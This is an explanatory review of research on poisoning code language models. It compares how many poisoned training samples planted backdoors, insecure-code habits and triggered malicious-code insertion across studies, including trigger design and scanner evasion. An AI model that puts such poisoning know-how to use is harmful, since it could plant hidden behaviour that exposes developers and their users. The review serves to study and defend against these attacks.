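# How much poisoned data it takes to change a code language model

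## What is data poisoning in a code model, and how is the dose measured?

Code language models are large language models that write, complete, repair and explain computer programs. They learn mostly from code that strangers have posted online, in public repositories, package registries and question-and-answer sites. Data poisoning means planting or altering examples in that material so that the model learns behaviour its developer does not want, such as a hidden response to a particular phrase or a habit of writing insecure code.

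Data poisoning is older than code models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces its use on deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment that added digital stickers to training images of stop signs to make an image classifier misread the signs. Much of the work since then has focused on how much data an attacker must corrupt. Corrupting a tenth of a training set is hopeless when the set holds hundreds of millions of files, but corrupting a few dozen files can be feasible. Published figures cover most of that range, partly because researchers count poisoned data in different ways.

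### The training stages, and whose code enters them

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words, or fragments of words and code) through the network and adjusts it to predict each token from the ones before it. Some developers then add a "mid-training" stage with more carefully selected data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or behaviour, such as following instructions. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training reinforces the attempts that pass automatic tests, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained the largest of its six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in mid-training and 330 billion in supervised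 fine-tuning.

Code models are pretrained on a lot of code written by outsiders. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2: The Next Generation* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents in unusual detail the data used to train StarCoder2, an open family of code models. Most of it is source code from public GitHub repositories. The rest includes discussions of bugs, proposed changes ("pull requests"), computational notebooks, Stack Overflow answers and documentation for packages on registries such as npm and PyPI. Anyone with an account can write to most of these places.

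Code can also reach a model indirectly, through training material built from it. The K2 Team took snippets of 20 to 30 lines from RefineCode, a public code corpus, and had another model write a programming exercise based on each one. They made five passes over 57 million Python files. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes turning GitHub pull requests into runnable bug-fixing tasks and using such tasks in both mid-training and reinforcement learning.

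Developers choose fine-tuning data with more care, but strangers wrote much of that too. CodeSearchNet, a popular set of over two million functions paired with comments, comes from GitHub. Its makers filtered it for licence, length, uniqueness and documentation but did not check whether the code was secure, as *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) points out. Specialised security sets can be tiny. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) mentions one with 465 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, and a search through 145 million commits (saved changes to a project) that yielded 456 usable snippets. Companies also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and attackers could poison that too, though researchers have studied how practical this is much less.

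### A harmless backdoor

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example of data poisoning. The attacker takes a training example containing a Java function that reverses text, adds a line of code that can never run, and replaces the function's description with a false one about loading training data from disk. After fine-tuning on enough such pairs, a model that summarises code tends to give the false description for any function containing that line, but it describes other functions normally.

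The altered pair is a poisoned sample. The dead line is the trigger, the input feature that activates the learned behaviour, and that behaviour is called a backdoor. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "poisoned sample" for examples that carry a trigger. A broader definition, covering any example that someone alters or plants to teach unwanted behaviour, is more useful because some poisoning works without a trigger.

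Two percentages describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. The false trigger rate is the percentage of clean inputs on which it does so. Wang and colleagues write both with one formula:

$$\text{Rate}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[M(x) = \tau]$$

M is the poisoned model, τ is the attacker's target output, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the ASR when D is a set of triggered inputs and the false trigger rate when D is a set of clean inputs. With the test set of 10,000 functions, a single misfire on clean code is a false trigger rate of 0.01%. An attacker wants a high ASR and a false trigger rate near zero, since random misfires would expose the backdoor.

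An ASR also depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues require the target sentence itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which covers general language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues counted how often the trigger made a model switch from English to German in one experiment and measured how garbled its text became in another. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports both success on a single attempt and success at least once in 32 attempts. These two rates can differ greatly, since a backdoor that fires on 1% of attempts has a 27.5% chance of firing at least once in 32 independent attempts.

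### Effects other than backdoors

A backdoor leaves ordinary use mostly intact. Wang and colleagues tracked the general quality of their models' summaries and said they would discuss any drop of more than 5% compared with a clean model. They mention no such drop when they raised the poisoned share of the training set from 0.01% to 10%.

Poison can instead make a model more likely to answer ordinary prompts with insecure code, such as a database query that an intruder could hijack. Careless code in the training set can have the same effect, even without an attacker.

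The crudest effect of poisoning is that the model makes more mistakes of every kind. Chen and colleagues describe lowering accuracy as the primary aim of poisoning attacks on neural networks, and planting backdoors as a more recent use of them.

These effects may set in at different doses. Clean training data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to counteract the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Triggers built from rarer tokens tended to succeed more often, although the correlations were mostly small, and in one of the three models they were too weak to rule out chance. By contrast, every clean example of a query in the corpus counteracts a habit of writing insecure queries, and nearly all the clean data counteracts general damage. This suggests that backdoors need the smallest dose and general damage the largest. However, this is an inference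 from how training works, and a dose measured for one effect cannot be assumed to apply to the others.

Some effects are also easier to detect than others. A clean model will almost never summarise a string-reversing function as a data loader, so a few such summaries are good evidence of a backdoor. Insecure code is weaker evidence because clean models often write it too. *Secure-Instruct* cites a 2022 evaluation that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code produced by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. If poison raised such a rate from 40% to 42%, the standard sample-size formula shows that a researcher would need roughly 9,500 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A study with a few hundred prompts would probably report no effect.

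### What the dose is a share of

The simplest measure of dose is the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned samples. The poisoning rate divides that count by the size of the training set. A rate is uninformative until one knows what the researcher divided by, as fifty poisoned files show:

| Training set | Size | Fifty poisoned files as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Small security fine-tuning set | 465 examples | 10.8% |
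| Ordinary fine-tuning set | 10,000 files | 0.5% |
| CodeSearchNet, Java training set | 454,451 functions | 0.011% |
| Java files in StarCoder2's training data | 62 million files | 0.00008% |
| All files in a large public corpus | 654 million files | 0.0000076% |

The second row and the last differ by a factor of 65,400, with the same fifty files in both.

Studies define "sample" differently. In CodeSearchNet, a sample is one function, and Wang and colleagues found that half the repositories in its Java portion contribute at least twenty functions. StarCoder2's developers packed each repository into a single training example. One compromised repository could therefore count as twenty poisoned samples in CodeSearchNet but only one in StarCoder2's training data.

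Pretraining researchers often count tokens instead of files. The poisoned share of tokens matches the poisoned share of files only if the poisoned files are of average length. StarCoder2's largest source-code collection works out to about 1,470 tokens per file, so if fifty poisoned files were each ten times that long, their share of tokens would be ten times their share of files. Souly and colleagues report that 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. The share was lower for the largest model because it was trained on more clean data with the same amount of poison.

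A third denominator is the number of samples that concern the same task. Suppose 50 poisoned files show an unsafe way to encrypt a password, and 450 clean files show a safe way. The poison is then 10% of the samples on that task, however many unrelated files the corpus contains. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and they included one clean refusal for every poisoned example. Adding harmless instructions lowered the overall poisoning rate, but poison always made up half of the examples that contained a harmful request. The experiments therefore tested dilution with unrelated data, but not what happens when clean examples of the same task outnumber the poison.

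The number of poisoned files an attacker plants can differ from the number used in training. Developers usually remove near-duplicates, so fifty almost identical poisoned files may be reduced to one. Repetition can also raise the number. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured what happens when developers train on every past version of a file and not just the latest. In a typical repository, the past versions together amount to about 19 copies of the current code, and a merged bug fix reappears in a median of 18 later file versions. Merged poison would presumably persist in much the same way. Standard near-duplicate removal, applied across versions, reduces the 19 copies to about two. Developers can also repeat data by training on the same dataset more than once. The largest StarCoder2 model was trained for about four and a half passes over its dataset, and Wang and colleagues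 made ten passes over theirs, so twenty poisoned samples gave their models two hundred exposures.

### What "minimum" can mean

When someone writes that an attack needs "as little as" some amount of poison, the figure may be the lowest dose the researchers tried, the lowest dose at which they could detect any effect, or the dose that reaches a success rate they picked in advance, such as 50% or 80%.

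The lowest dose at which an attack succeeds in an experiment is only an upper bound on the dose it needs, though people often cite it as the minimum. If an attack works at 1%, 5% and 10%, the experiment shows only that the minimum is 1% or less. Researchers made this mistake with code models. According to Wang and colleagues, most earlier backdoor studies used poisoning rates above 1% and none went below 0.1%, and a consensus formed that very low rates were ineffective. They then put twenty poisoned samples among 454,451, a rate of 0.004%, and still got backdoors.

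Those backdoors rarely worked on that full dataset. With a fixed line of dead code as the trigger, the ASR was 2% to 3%. The best combination of model and trigger reached 14.1%, and in one combination the backdoor never fired. In a set of 300,000 samples, the same twenty poisoned samples with the fixed trigger gave an ASR above 60% on two models. Twenty poisoned samples in 454,451 are therefore enough to create a detectable backdoor, but far too few to create one that works half the time.

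The widely quoted figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who tested 100, 250 and 500 in their main pretraining experiments. The attack failed at 100 and worked at 250, so the minimum for that backdoor on those models is above 100 and at most 250. They counted the attack as successful only if it raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, by a set amount, so 100 documents could have had a weaker effect.

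If a backdoor never fires in 300 triggered tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it never fires in 10,000 tests, the upper limit is 0.03%. The success rate also depends on how the model is trained. Wang and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 0.1% and varied only the batch size, which is the number of samples the model processes before each adjustment. The average ASR fell from above 80% with batches of one to below 5% with batches of 32.

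## How little poison has made code models write insecure code?

In one experiment with about 690 training examples, 20 poisoned samples were enough to make code models write insecure code. In another, 160 poisoned files among 240,000 were enough. But in a third, 90 poisoned samples among 18,000 had no effect on three of the five models. The researchers used different models, tried to teach them different code, and defined success differently across the three experiments. These differences seem to matter at least as much as the amount of poisoned data.

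Nearly all of these studies poisoned fine-tuning data, and the largest model tested has 34 billion parameters, so they are little evidence about coding agents poisoned in pretraining.

### Code completion

Code completion models suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two of these models, one based on GPT-2 and the other Pythia, which uses an older recurrent network design. They trained both on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, or about 250,000 files, given the dataset's average of 89 files per repository. For each insecure practice they wanted the models to suggest, they added 800 poisoned files, roughly 0.3% of the corpus.

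They tried to teach three insecure coding practices. The first was using ECB, an encryption mode that leaves repeated patterns in the data visible. The second was using SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. The third was hashing a password too few times when turning it into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

The effect of the same dose varied widely by model and by insecure choice. After poisoning, the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was a low hashing count in 75.7% of test files, up from 0.4%. ECB rose from 0% to 16.2%, while SSLv3 fell from 2.8% to 0.8%, although the model's estimated probability for SSLv3 went up slightly. In Pythia, SSLv3 rose from 0% to 59.5% and ECB from 0% to only 1.3%.

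Later researchers used larger pretrained models and less poison. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files that included 160 poisoned ones (0.2%). They worked with four well-known flaws:

- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser
- path traversal, which exposes files outside the intended folder
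- unsafe deserialization, in which loading a data file can run hidden commands
- SQL injection, which lets an attacker tamper with database queries

The team needed no artificial trigger, because each flaw arises in an ordinary programming situation, such as a web application about to display a page. They gave the 350-million-parameter model 40 new prompts for each flaw, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten completions contained the targeted insecure code. The plainest version of the attack succeeded on 41.9% of prompts, averaged over the four flaws and three epochs (passes over the training data). Before fine-tuning, the model produced the same flaws on 0% to 12.5% of prompts, or 3.75% on average. A model fine-tuned on clean files would have been a fairer baseline, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

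The attack also worked in larger training sets. With the same 160 files among 160,000 (0.1%), it succeeded on 36.3% of prompts. The team tried 240,000 files (0.067%) only for path traversal. The best result there was 77.5%, compared with 80% with 80,000 files.

To get 160 poisoned files, the team started from ten files and made sixteen copies of each insecure version. A developer who removed near-duplicates might be left with only about ten of them. But Aghakhani and colleagues point out that a real attacker might do better with 160 different files, so the experiment could also understate what that many files can do.

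Attackers can write some poison so that code scanners don't detect it. This greatly reduced the success of one version of the attack, TrojanPuzzle, which succeeded on 20.4% of prompts, but barely affected a simpler version, which succeeded on 41.3%.

Even less poison may be enough to keep an already poisoned model writing insecure code. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model by removing 4% of the neurons in certain layers and fine-tuning the model on 10,000 fresh files. When all the files were clean, the TrojanPuzzle attack's success rate on path traversal prompts fell from 55% to 37.5% after three epochs. When ten of the files were poisoned, it stayed at 55%. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only seven prompts out of 40, and after ten epochs the rate was 25% with or without the ten poisoned files.

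Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, introduced the CodeBreaker attack. They kept the 350-million-parameter model, the 80,000 files and the nominal 160 poisoned files, but 20 of the 160 were secure examples, so 140 files (0.175%) contained insecure code. They targeted cross-site scripting, the flaw that Aghakhani and colleagues had found hardest to teach, and used a code comment as the trigger. After one epoch, a model poisoned with a version of CodeBreaker produced insecure code in at least one of ten completions for 25 of 40 prompts containing the trigger (62.5%). Across all 40 prompts, 44.5% of completions were insecure. Without the trigger, the figures were one prompt in 40 and 0.5% of completions.

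An unusual comment makes a poor trigger because the victim writes the prompt and is unlikely to include such a comment. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) explain in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that the attacker has to pick something that already occurs in the victims' code, such as a licence notice or a common import line. Such triggers seem harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary code. When Yan and colleagues replaced the comment with an import line common in web applications, the model wrote insecure code for 16 of the 40 prompts that lacked the trigger. By the third epoch this had fallen to 5 of 40, which is still a lot for a backdoor meant to stay hidden.

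Each of these doses is for a single flaw, so an attacker who wants a model to make several kinds of mistake would ordinarily need separate poison for each. Rubel and colleagues outline a way around this, in which the attacker waits until the model is in use to choose the insecure code. They also report that most of the defences they tested gave little protection.

### Small datasets of described code

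In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues built a set of 823 short Python snippets with English descriptions and used about 690 of them for training. For 255 of the descriptions they had both a secure and an insecure snippet, so they could poison an example by replacing the secure code with the insecure code and leaving the description unchanged. The attack used no trigger and was meant to make the model write insecure code whenever someone described a similar task.

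The researchers sorted 24 types of vulnerability into three groups and poisoned one group at a time. With 20 poisoned samples (2.9% of the training set), the two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, wrote vulnerable code for 12% to 41% of the relevant test descriptions. A recurrent network trained from scratch did so for 6% to 9%. The researchers inspected every snippet by hand and found no vulnerable code from the unpoisoned models.

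The team varied the number of poisoned samples from 5 to 40. In the pretrained models, every five additional samples raised the success rate by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The highest rate was about 81%, with less than 6% of the training set poisoned. The individual figures are imprecise because each group had only 33 or 34 test prompts. For example, the 41% result is 14 successes out of 34, which is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 58%.

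The highest dose was 6% of the whole dataset, but it may have been 100% of the training examples for the tasks in question. Two of the three groups contained 73 vulnerable samples each. If the 33 test prompts came from those 73, 40 were left for training, which is exactly the maximum dose. At that dose, the training data probably included no secure examples of those tasks.

### Instruction-tuned models

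Developers turn a completion model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good answers. In *Double Backdoored* (2024), Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues did this with 16,393 Python examples and three open models of about 7 billion parameters (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2). In 81 of the examples (0.5%), they added a trigger phrase to the request and a few lines of malicious code to the answer. When the trigger was present, the models put malicious code into 76.9% to 86.3% of their answers to standard programming problems. Without it, the rate was 0.5% to 0.8%. When they poisoned 3% of the examples, the attack worked almost every time.

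They also ran a version with no trigger phrase, in which the malicious code was supposed to appear whenever a user asked for help with files, processes, networks or automation. With 162 poisoned samples (1%), it appeared in 75.5% to 86.7% of answers to such requests and in about 1% of answers to others. With half as many poisoned samples, the attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time on all three models.

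These models learned to solve the problem as asked and then add a separate block of malicious code, rather than to write subtly insecure code. In the main experiments the block always came at the end, between distinctive tags, which is an easy pattern to learn. When the researchers worked the malicious lines into the program less uniformly, the success rate of the 0.5% backdoor fell to 44.3% for CodeLlama and 57.6% for DeepSeek-Coder but hardly changed for StarCoder2.

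Clean versions of the models inserted malicious code in 57% to 81% of answers when the researchers asked them to. The poison only had to link this existing ability to a phrase, which may be why 81 samples were enough.

The attack depended heavily on concentrating the poison on one kind of request. When Hossen and colleagues instead spread the same 1% of poison over randomly chosen requests, imitating an earlier attack called AutoPoison, the resulting models gave malicious answers 0.3% to 1.0% of the time, no more often than clean models. Data cleaning also weakened the attack. When the team had GPT-3.5 discard answers that did not fit their requests, success rates fell to 4.6% or less, even with 5% to 10% of the dataset poisoned.

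Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, found much weaker effects at similar doses. They used 17,997 Python examples from the same public collection. Their trigger was a sentence in which the user says they cannot write code, on the theory that such users will not notice flaws in the answer. At 0.01% and 0.1% (about 2 and 18 samples), the attack never worked on any of five models. At 0.3%, or about 54 samples, it worked only on DeepSeek-Coder, in 4.3% of tests. At 1%, success rates ranged from 0% to 57.7%.

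The 0.3% that Wu and Sang describe as the minimum rate for the attack to have an effect applies to only one of five models, and the attack's success rate on that model was low at 0.3%.

The two studies used three of the same models, so their results at 0.5% can be set side by side:

| Model | Hossen and colleagues, 81 samples | Wu and Sang, about 90 samples |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.3% | 29.6% |
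| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 81.7% | 37.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 76.9% | 0% |

The dose cannot explain these gaps, and the training data came from the same source. One likely reason is that Hossen and colleagues accepted any malicious code, as judged by GPT-3.5, while Wu and Sang wanted one particular program, which would search the user's computer for datasets and poison them too. Longer programs seem to be harder to implant. In a separate test at a 5% poisoning rate, Wu and Sang lengthened the malicious code from 38 to 732 characters, and the success rate fell from 95.1% to 70.7% on DeepSeek-Coder, though it stayed at 100% on CodeLlama. The studies also used different triggers and training settings, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

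### When the attacker also controls the training

Some of the most striking results come from what Schuster and colleagues call model poisoning, in which the attacker not only supplies poisoned files but also fine-tunes a finished model on them alone. Those files make up 100% of the data in that run, however large the original corpus was, and the attacker decides how often to repeat them. Schuster and colleagues made five passes over the files with the GPT-2 model and sixty with Pythia. Using 800 poisoned files this way is therefore not comparable with hiding 800 among 250,000.

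Model poisoning made ECB the GPT-2 model's top suggestion in 75.3% of test files, compared with 16.2% for data poisoning alone. The paper's case studies, in which the model recommends ECB for a chosen project with 100% confidence, also used model poisoning. But control over training did not help with the low hashing count, which model poisoning made the top suggestion in only 0.1% of files, compared with 75.7% for data poisoning.

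Schuster and colleagues also tried to affect only selected repositories, which worked better when the attacker controlled training. With this model poisoning, the low hashing count became the top suggestion in 62.8% of files in the chosen repositories and 0.2% of files elsewhere. With data poisoning, the figures were 49.3% and 41.1%, so the attack affected other repositories almost as often as the chosen ones.

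In Wu and Sang's work, a backdoor in 20% of the training set worked on most of the models in every test. They note that an attacker usually cannot control the proportion of poison in a dataset that the victim assembles. Rates this high make more sense for an attacker who trains a model and releases it for others to download.

### Why the figures vary so much

Part of the variation comes from how many attempts the model gets. Hossen and colleagues define the attack success rate for $k$ attempts as

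$$\text{ASR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers the model generates for a prompt, $t$ is the number of those that are malicious, and the average runs over all prompts. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all harmless. When $k$ is 1, the formula reduces to $t/n$, the share of malicious answers, which is what Hossen and colleagues report. The 41.9% figure from Aghakhani and colleagues allows ten attempts per prompt. With fifty attempts, the same models reach 56.9%. None of these studies requires every attempt to succeed, which would be the strictest possible standard.

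In the CodeBreaker results, 44.5% of completions were insecure, and 62.5% of prompts produced at least one insecure completion in ten attempts. If every completion had an independent 44.5% chance of being insecure, the second figure would be 99.7%. Instead, the attack never worked on at least 15 of the 40 prompts, and on the rest it worked, on average, about 70% of the time or more. A programmer who keeps asking for new suggestions is therefore in less danger than the average rate implies, except on the prompts where the model nearly always gives insecure code.

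A loose measure can hide the effect of poisoning completely. Schuster and colleagues also counted how often the insecure option was among the model's top five suggestions. For ECB and the GPT-2 model, it was there 100% of the time both before and after poisoning.

The task also matters, even within a single study. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute their poor results on cross-site scripting to the rarity of the insecure code, which occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they collected. The attack did best on path traversal and unsafe deserialization, for which the insecure code occurred 504 and 87 times respectively. It may be easier to make a model favour code it has seen before than to teach it something new.

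The number of competing secure examples also differed. Judging by their frequency in the team's data, a training set of 80,000 files would have contained roughly 440 secure examples for cross-site scripting but only 30 for path traversal. The 160 poisoned files made up 0.2% of the training set in both cases, but they were a minority of the relevant examples for cross-site scripting and a large majority for path traversal. Competition does not fully explain the results, because the attack still worked well for unsafe deserialization, which would have had about 280 secure examples. Doses from other tasks, such as the code summarization that Wang and colleagues studied, are even less likely to carry over.

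A model's family has affected its susceptibility to poisoning more consistently than its size has. The StarCoder2 models resisted Wu and Sang's low doses better than CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder did. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen was slightly less susceptible than the 350-million-parameter one, at 35.4% against 41.9%, but Hossen and colleagues compared models from 6.7 to 34 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and susceptibility to their backdoor. Pretraining may make a model easier to poison, since attacks had low success rates on the recurrent network that Cotroneo and colleagues trained from scratch, but that network was also much worse at writing code.

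In the CodeGen experiments, training longer on the same poisoned data often weakened the attack. Aghakhani and colleagues saw success on path traversal fall from 72.5% after two epochs to 45% after ten, a result they called surprising. Image classifiers tend to fit poison more closely as training continues. For CodeBreaker with the comment trigger, the number of insecure completions out of 400 fell from 178 after the first epoch to 138 and then 123. A success rate averaged over epochs, or taken from the best one, can therefore differ a good deal from that of the model a developer would release.

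### The doses compared

The table covers attacks in which the attacker changes only the data. "One in ten" means at least one insecure completion in ten attempts. Poisoning rates are shares of training files or examples.

| Study | Model | Training set | Poison count and rate | Insecure behaviour | Success | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2-based model, Pythia | About 250,000 files | 800 per habit, about 0.3% | Weak encryption settings | 0.8–75.7%, as top suggestion | 0–2.8%, clean model |
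| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | 80,000 files | 160, 0.2% | Four web and database flaws | 41.9%, one in ten | 3.75%, before fine-tuning |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | 160,000 files | 160, 0.1% | Same four flaws | 36.3%, one in ten | 3.75%, before fine-tuning |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | 240,000 files | 160, 0.067% | Path traversal | 77.5%, one in ten, best epoch | 12.5%, before fine-tuning |
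| Yan and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | 80,000 files | 140 insecure files, 0.175% | Cross-site scripting | 62.5%, one in ten; 44.5% per attempt | 2.5% and 0.5%, without trigger |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | CodeBERT, CodeT5+ | About 690 examples | 20, 2.9% | 24 types of vulnerability | 12–41% | 0%, clean model |
| Hossen and colleagues | Three models, about 7B | 16,393 examples | 81, 0.5% | Added malicious code, with trigger | 76.9–86.3% per attempt | 0.5–0.8%, without trigger |
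| Hossen and colleagues | Three models, about 7B | 16,393 examples | 162, 1% | Added malicious code, no trigger phrase | 75.5–86.7% per attempt | 0.9–1.1%, other requests |
| Wu and Sang | Five models, 3B to 15B | 17,997 examples | About 54, 0.3% | One specific malicious program | 4.3% on one model, 0% on four | 0%, without trigger |
| Wu and Sang | Five models, 3B to 15B | 17,997 examples | About 90, 0.5% | One specific malicious program | 29.6% and 37.7% on two models, 0% on three | 0%, without trigger |

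## What happens to a code model as the dose rises in small steps?

Most of the experiments on insecure code tried only a few doses, so they cannot show at what dose an attack begins to work. Wu and Sang, for instance, tested about 18 poisoned samples and about 54, but nothing in between. Wang and colleagues raised the dose in much smaller steps, sometimes one sample at a time. With 10,000 training samples, three poisoned ones did nothing, while nine usually produced a backdoor that fired on more than 80% of triggered inputs.

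### From three poisoned samples to nine

The three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, summarise Java functions, and the backdoor was meant to make them produce the false summary about loading data from disk. For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 functions from CodeSearchNet for ten epochs, with a batch size of one. They poisoned from 1 to 1,000 of the functions, or 0.01% to 10%.

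They repeated this with three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code every time. A grammar trigger is dead code that varies a little because a program assembles it from a small set of interchangeable parts. For generated triggers, CodeT5+ wrote a new one for each sample, so hardly any two were alike. Three models and three kinds of trigger made nine combinations at each dose.

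| Poisoned samples in 10,000 | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.03% | About 0% |
| 8 | 0.08% | CodeT5 42–71%; CodeT5+ above 90%; PLBART 59% and 89% with grammar and fixed triggers |
| 9 | 0.09% | Above 80% in eight of nine combinations |
| 10 | 0.1% | Above 80% in eight of nine; 9.4% in the ninth |
| More than 50 | Above 0.5% | Above 95% in all nine |

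The exception was PLBART with generated triggers, which needed a larger dose but also passed 95% in the end.

The rise is strikingly steep, but a steep curve alone doesn't establish a true threshold. Exactly where the rise occurs is less certain. With grammar triggers, CodeT5's success rate was 42.4% at eight poisoned samples and above 80% at nine. One extra sample seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. At such small counts, it probably also matters which functions carry the poison and when the model sees them.

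Across the low doses, fixed triggers generally succeeded more often than grammar triggers, and grammar triggers more often than generated ones. Wang and colleagues had predicted this order because a pattern that never changes should be easier to learn. But at eight samples, CodeT5 responded to 71.1% of generated triggers and only 51.4% of fixed ones.

Raising the poisoning rate far above 1% barely helped the attacker and made the backdoor easier to notice. At rates between 0.5% and 1%, the attack already succeeded more than 99% of the time, and false trigger rates mostly stayed below 0.1%. At 10%, with generated triggers, CodeT5 gave the false summary for 1.2% of clean functions, or about 120 of the 10,000 in the test set. Generated triggers caused the most false activations, probably because a model that has learned to respond to many variants of a trigger will sometimes respond to ordinary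 code that resembles one.

### Twenty poisoned samples in a growing dataset

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the number of poisoned samples at 20 and increased the training data from 100,000 samples to 300,000, and then to the full Java training set of 454,451.

Up to 300,000 samples, fixed triggers kept working on more than 70% of inputs with CodeT5 and more than 60% with CodeT5+. PLBART never learned the backdoor at any of these sizes, so the team left it out of the test on the full set. The other two models gave these success rates:

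| Model and trigger | 20 in 300,000 (0.0067%) | 20 in 454,451 (0.0044%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fixed | 82.9% | 2.16% |
| CodeT5, grammar | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| CodeT5, generated | Below 2% | 0% |
| CodeT5+, fixed | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| CodeT5+, grammar | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| CodeT5+, generated | 49.3% | 0.02% |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that 20 samples in the full set "successfully implants backdoors". The success rates range from 0% to 14.1%, so this is true only in the sense that some of the resulting models respond to the trigger more often than chance. The two lowest rates are no higher than the rate at which such models misfire on clean code. Including PLBART would presumably have added three more failures.

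The result at 300,000 samples is better evidence of danger. Twenty poisoned samples produced a backdoor that worked 82.9% of the time, at a poisoning rate fifteen times lower than 0.1%, the lowest rate earlier studies had tested. The result also suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters, not just the rate, since one poisoned sample in 10,000 is a higher rate and had no effect.

The backdoor's success rate does not fall steadily as clean data is added. With grammar triggers, CodeT5's success rate was about 10% at 250,000 samples but 51.8% at 300,000. More clean data should not strengthen a backdoor, so chance differences between training runs may change the success rate by tens of percentage points. The collapse in the fixed trigger's success rate between 300,000 and 454,451 samples is less likely to be due to chance, because it happened in both models.

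Wang and colleagues chose 20 poisoned functions to represent a single compromised repository, but they picked the functions at random. Twenty functions from one repository would resemble each other more, so a model might associate the false summary with that project's style instead of the trigger. The experiment therefore probably slightly overstates what an attacker who controls a single repository could achieve.

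### How training settings move the curve

The steep rise between three and nine samples was observed under one set of training choices. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of one, partly because developers with limited memory often need small batches and partly because it made the backdoors most effective. With ten poisoned samples, average success fell from above 80% to below 5% at a batch size of 32, a drop related to how training uses each batch.

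In the simplest form of training, each adjustment to the model's parameters θ is an average over the batch:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here B is the batch size, ℓᵢ is the model's error on sample i, ∇ℓᵢ is how that error changes with the parameters, and η sets the size of the update. A poisoned sample determines the whole update when the batch size is one, but at 32 it usually shares the update with 31 clean samples, and its contribution is divided by 32.

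But the same division applies to every clean sample, so larger batches do not change the poison's share of the training. They reduce the total amount of learning unless the developer takes bigger steps or trains for longer. Ten epochs over 10,000 samples take 100,000 adjustments at a batch size of one but only about 3,100 at 32. PLBART had hardly learned to summarise at a batch size of 32. Its score on BLEU-4, a 100-point measure of how closely its summaries match human ones, dropped to 2.7, compared with 18.3 for a clean model trained with the default settings. Its failure to learn the backdoor is therefore weak evidence that larger batches protect against poisoning.

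The results for CodeT5 and CodeT5+ are better evidence that large batches help. Both models still scored above 17, compared with about 19 for clean models, so the reduced training was enough for ordinary summaries but apparently not for a pattern that appeared in ten samples. Wang and colleagues suggest larger batches as a precaution, but they did not vary the step size. Developers often raise it along with the batch size, which might partly restore the backdoor.

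The number of epochs can matter as much as the number of poisoned samples. With five poisoned samples in 10,000, CodeT5 and PLBART almost never produced the false summary during the first three epochs, and the success rate rose only later. With ten, the success rate for most combinations levelled off after the fourth epoch. With 500, it was above 99% after one epoch.

Training for longer could also weaken the backdoor. CodeT5+ trained on five samples with the fixed trigger responded to more than 90% of triggered inputs after the fourth epoch, but to only about 25% after the tenth. Wang and colleagues suspect that by then the model had memorised the five poisoned functions whole and no longer recognised the trigger in unfamiliar code. Aghakhani and colleagues saw a similar decline with 160 poisoned files, though memorising each file seems a less obvious explanation in that case.

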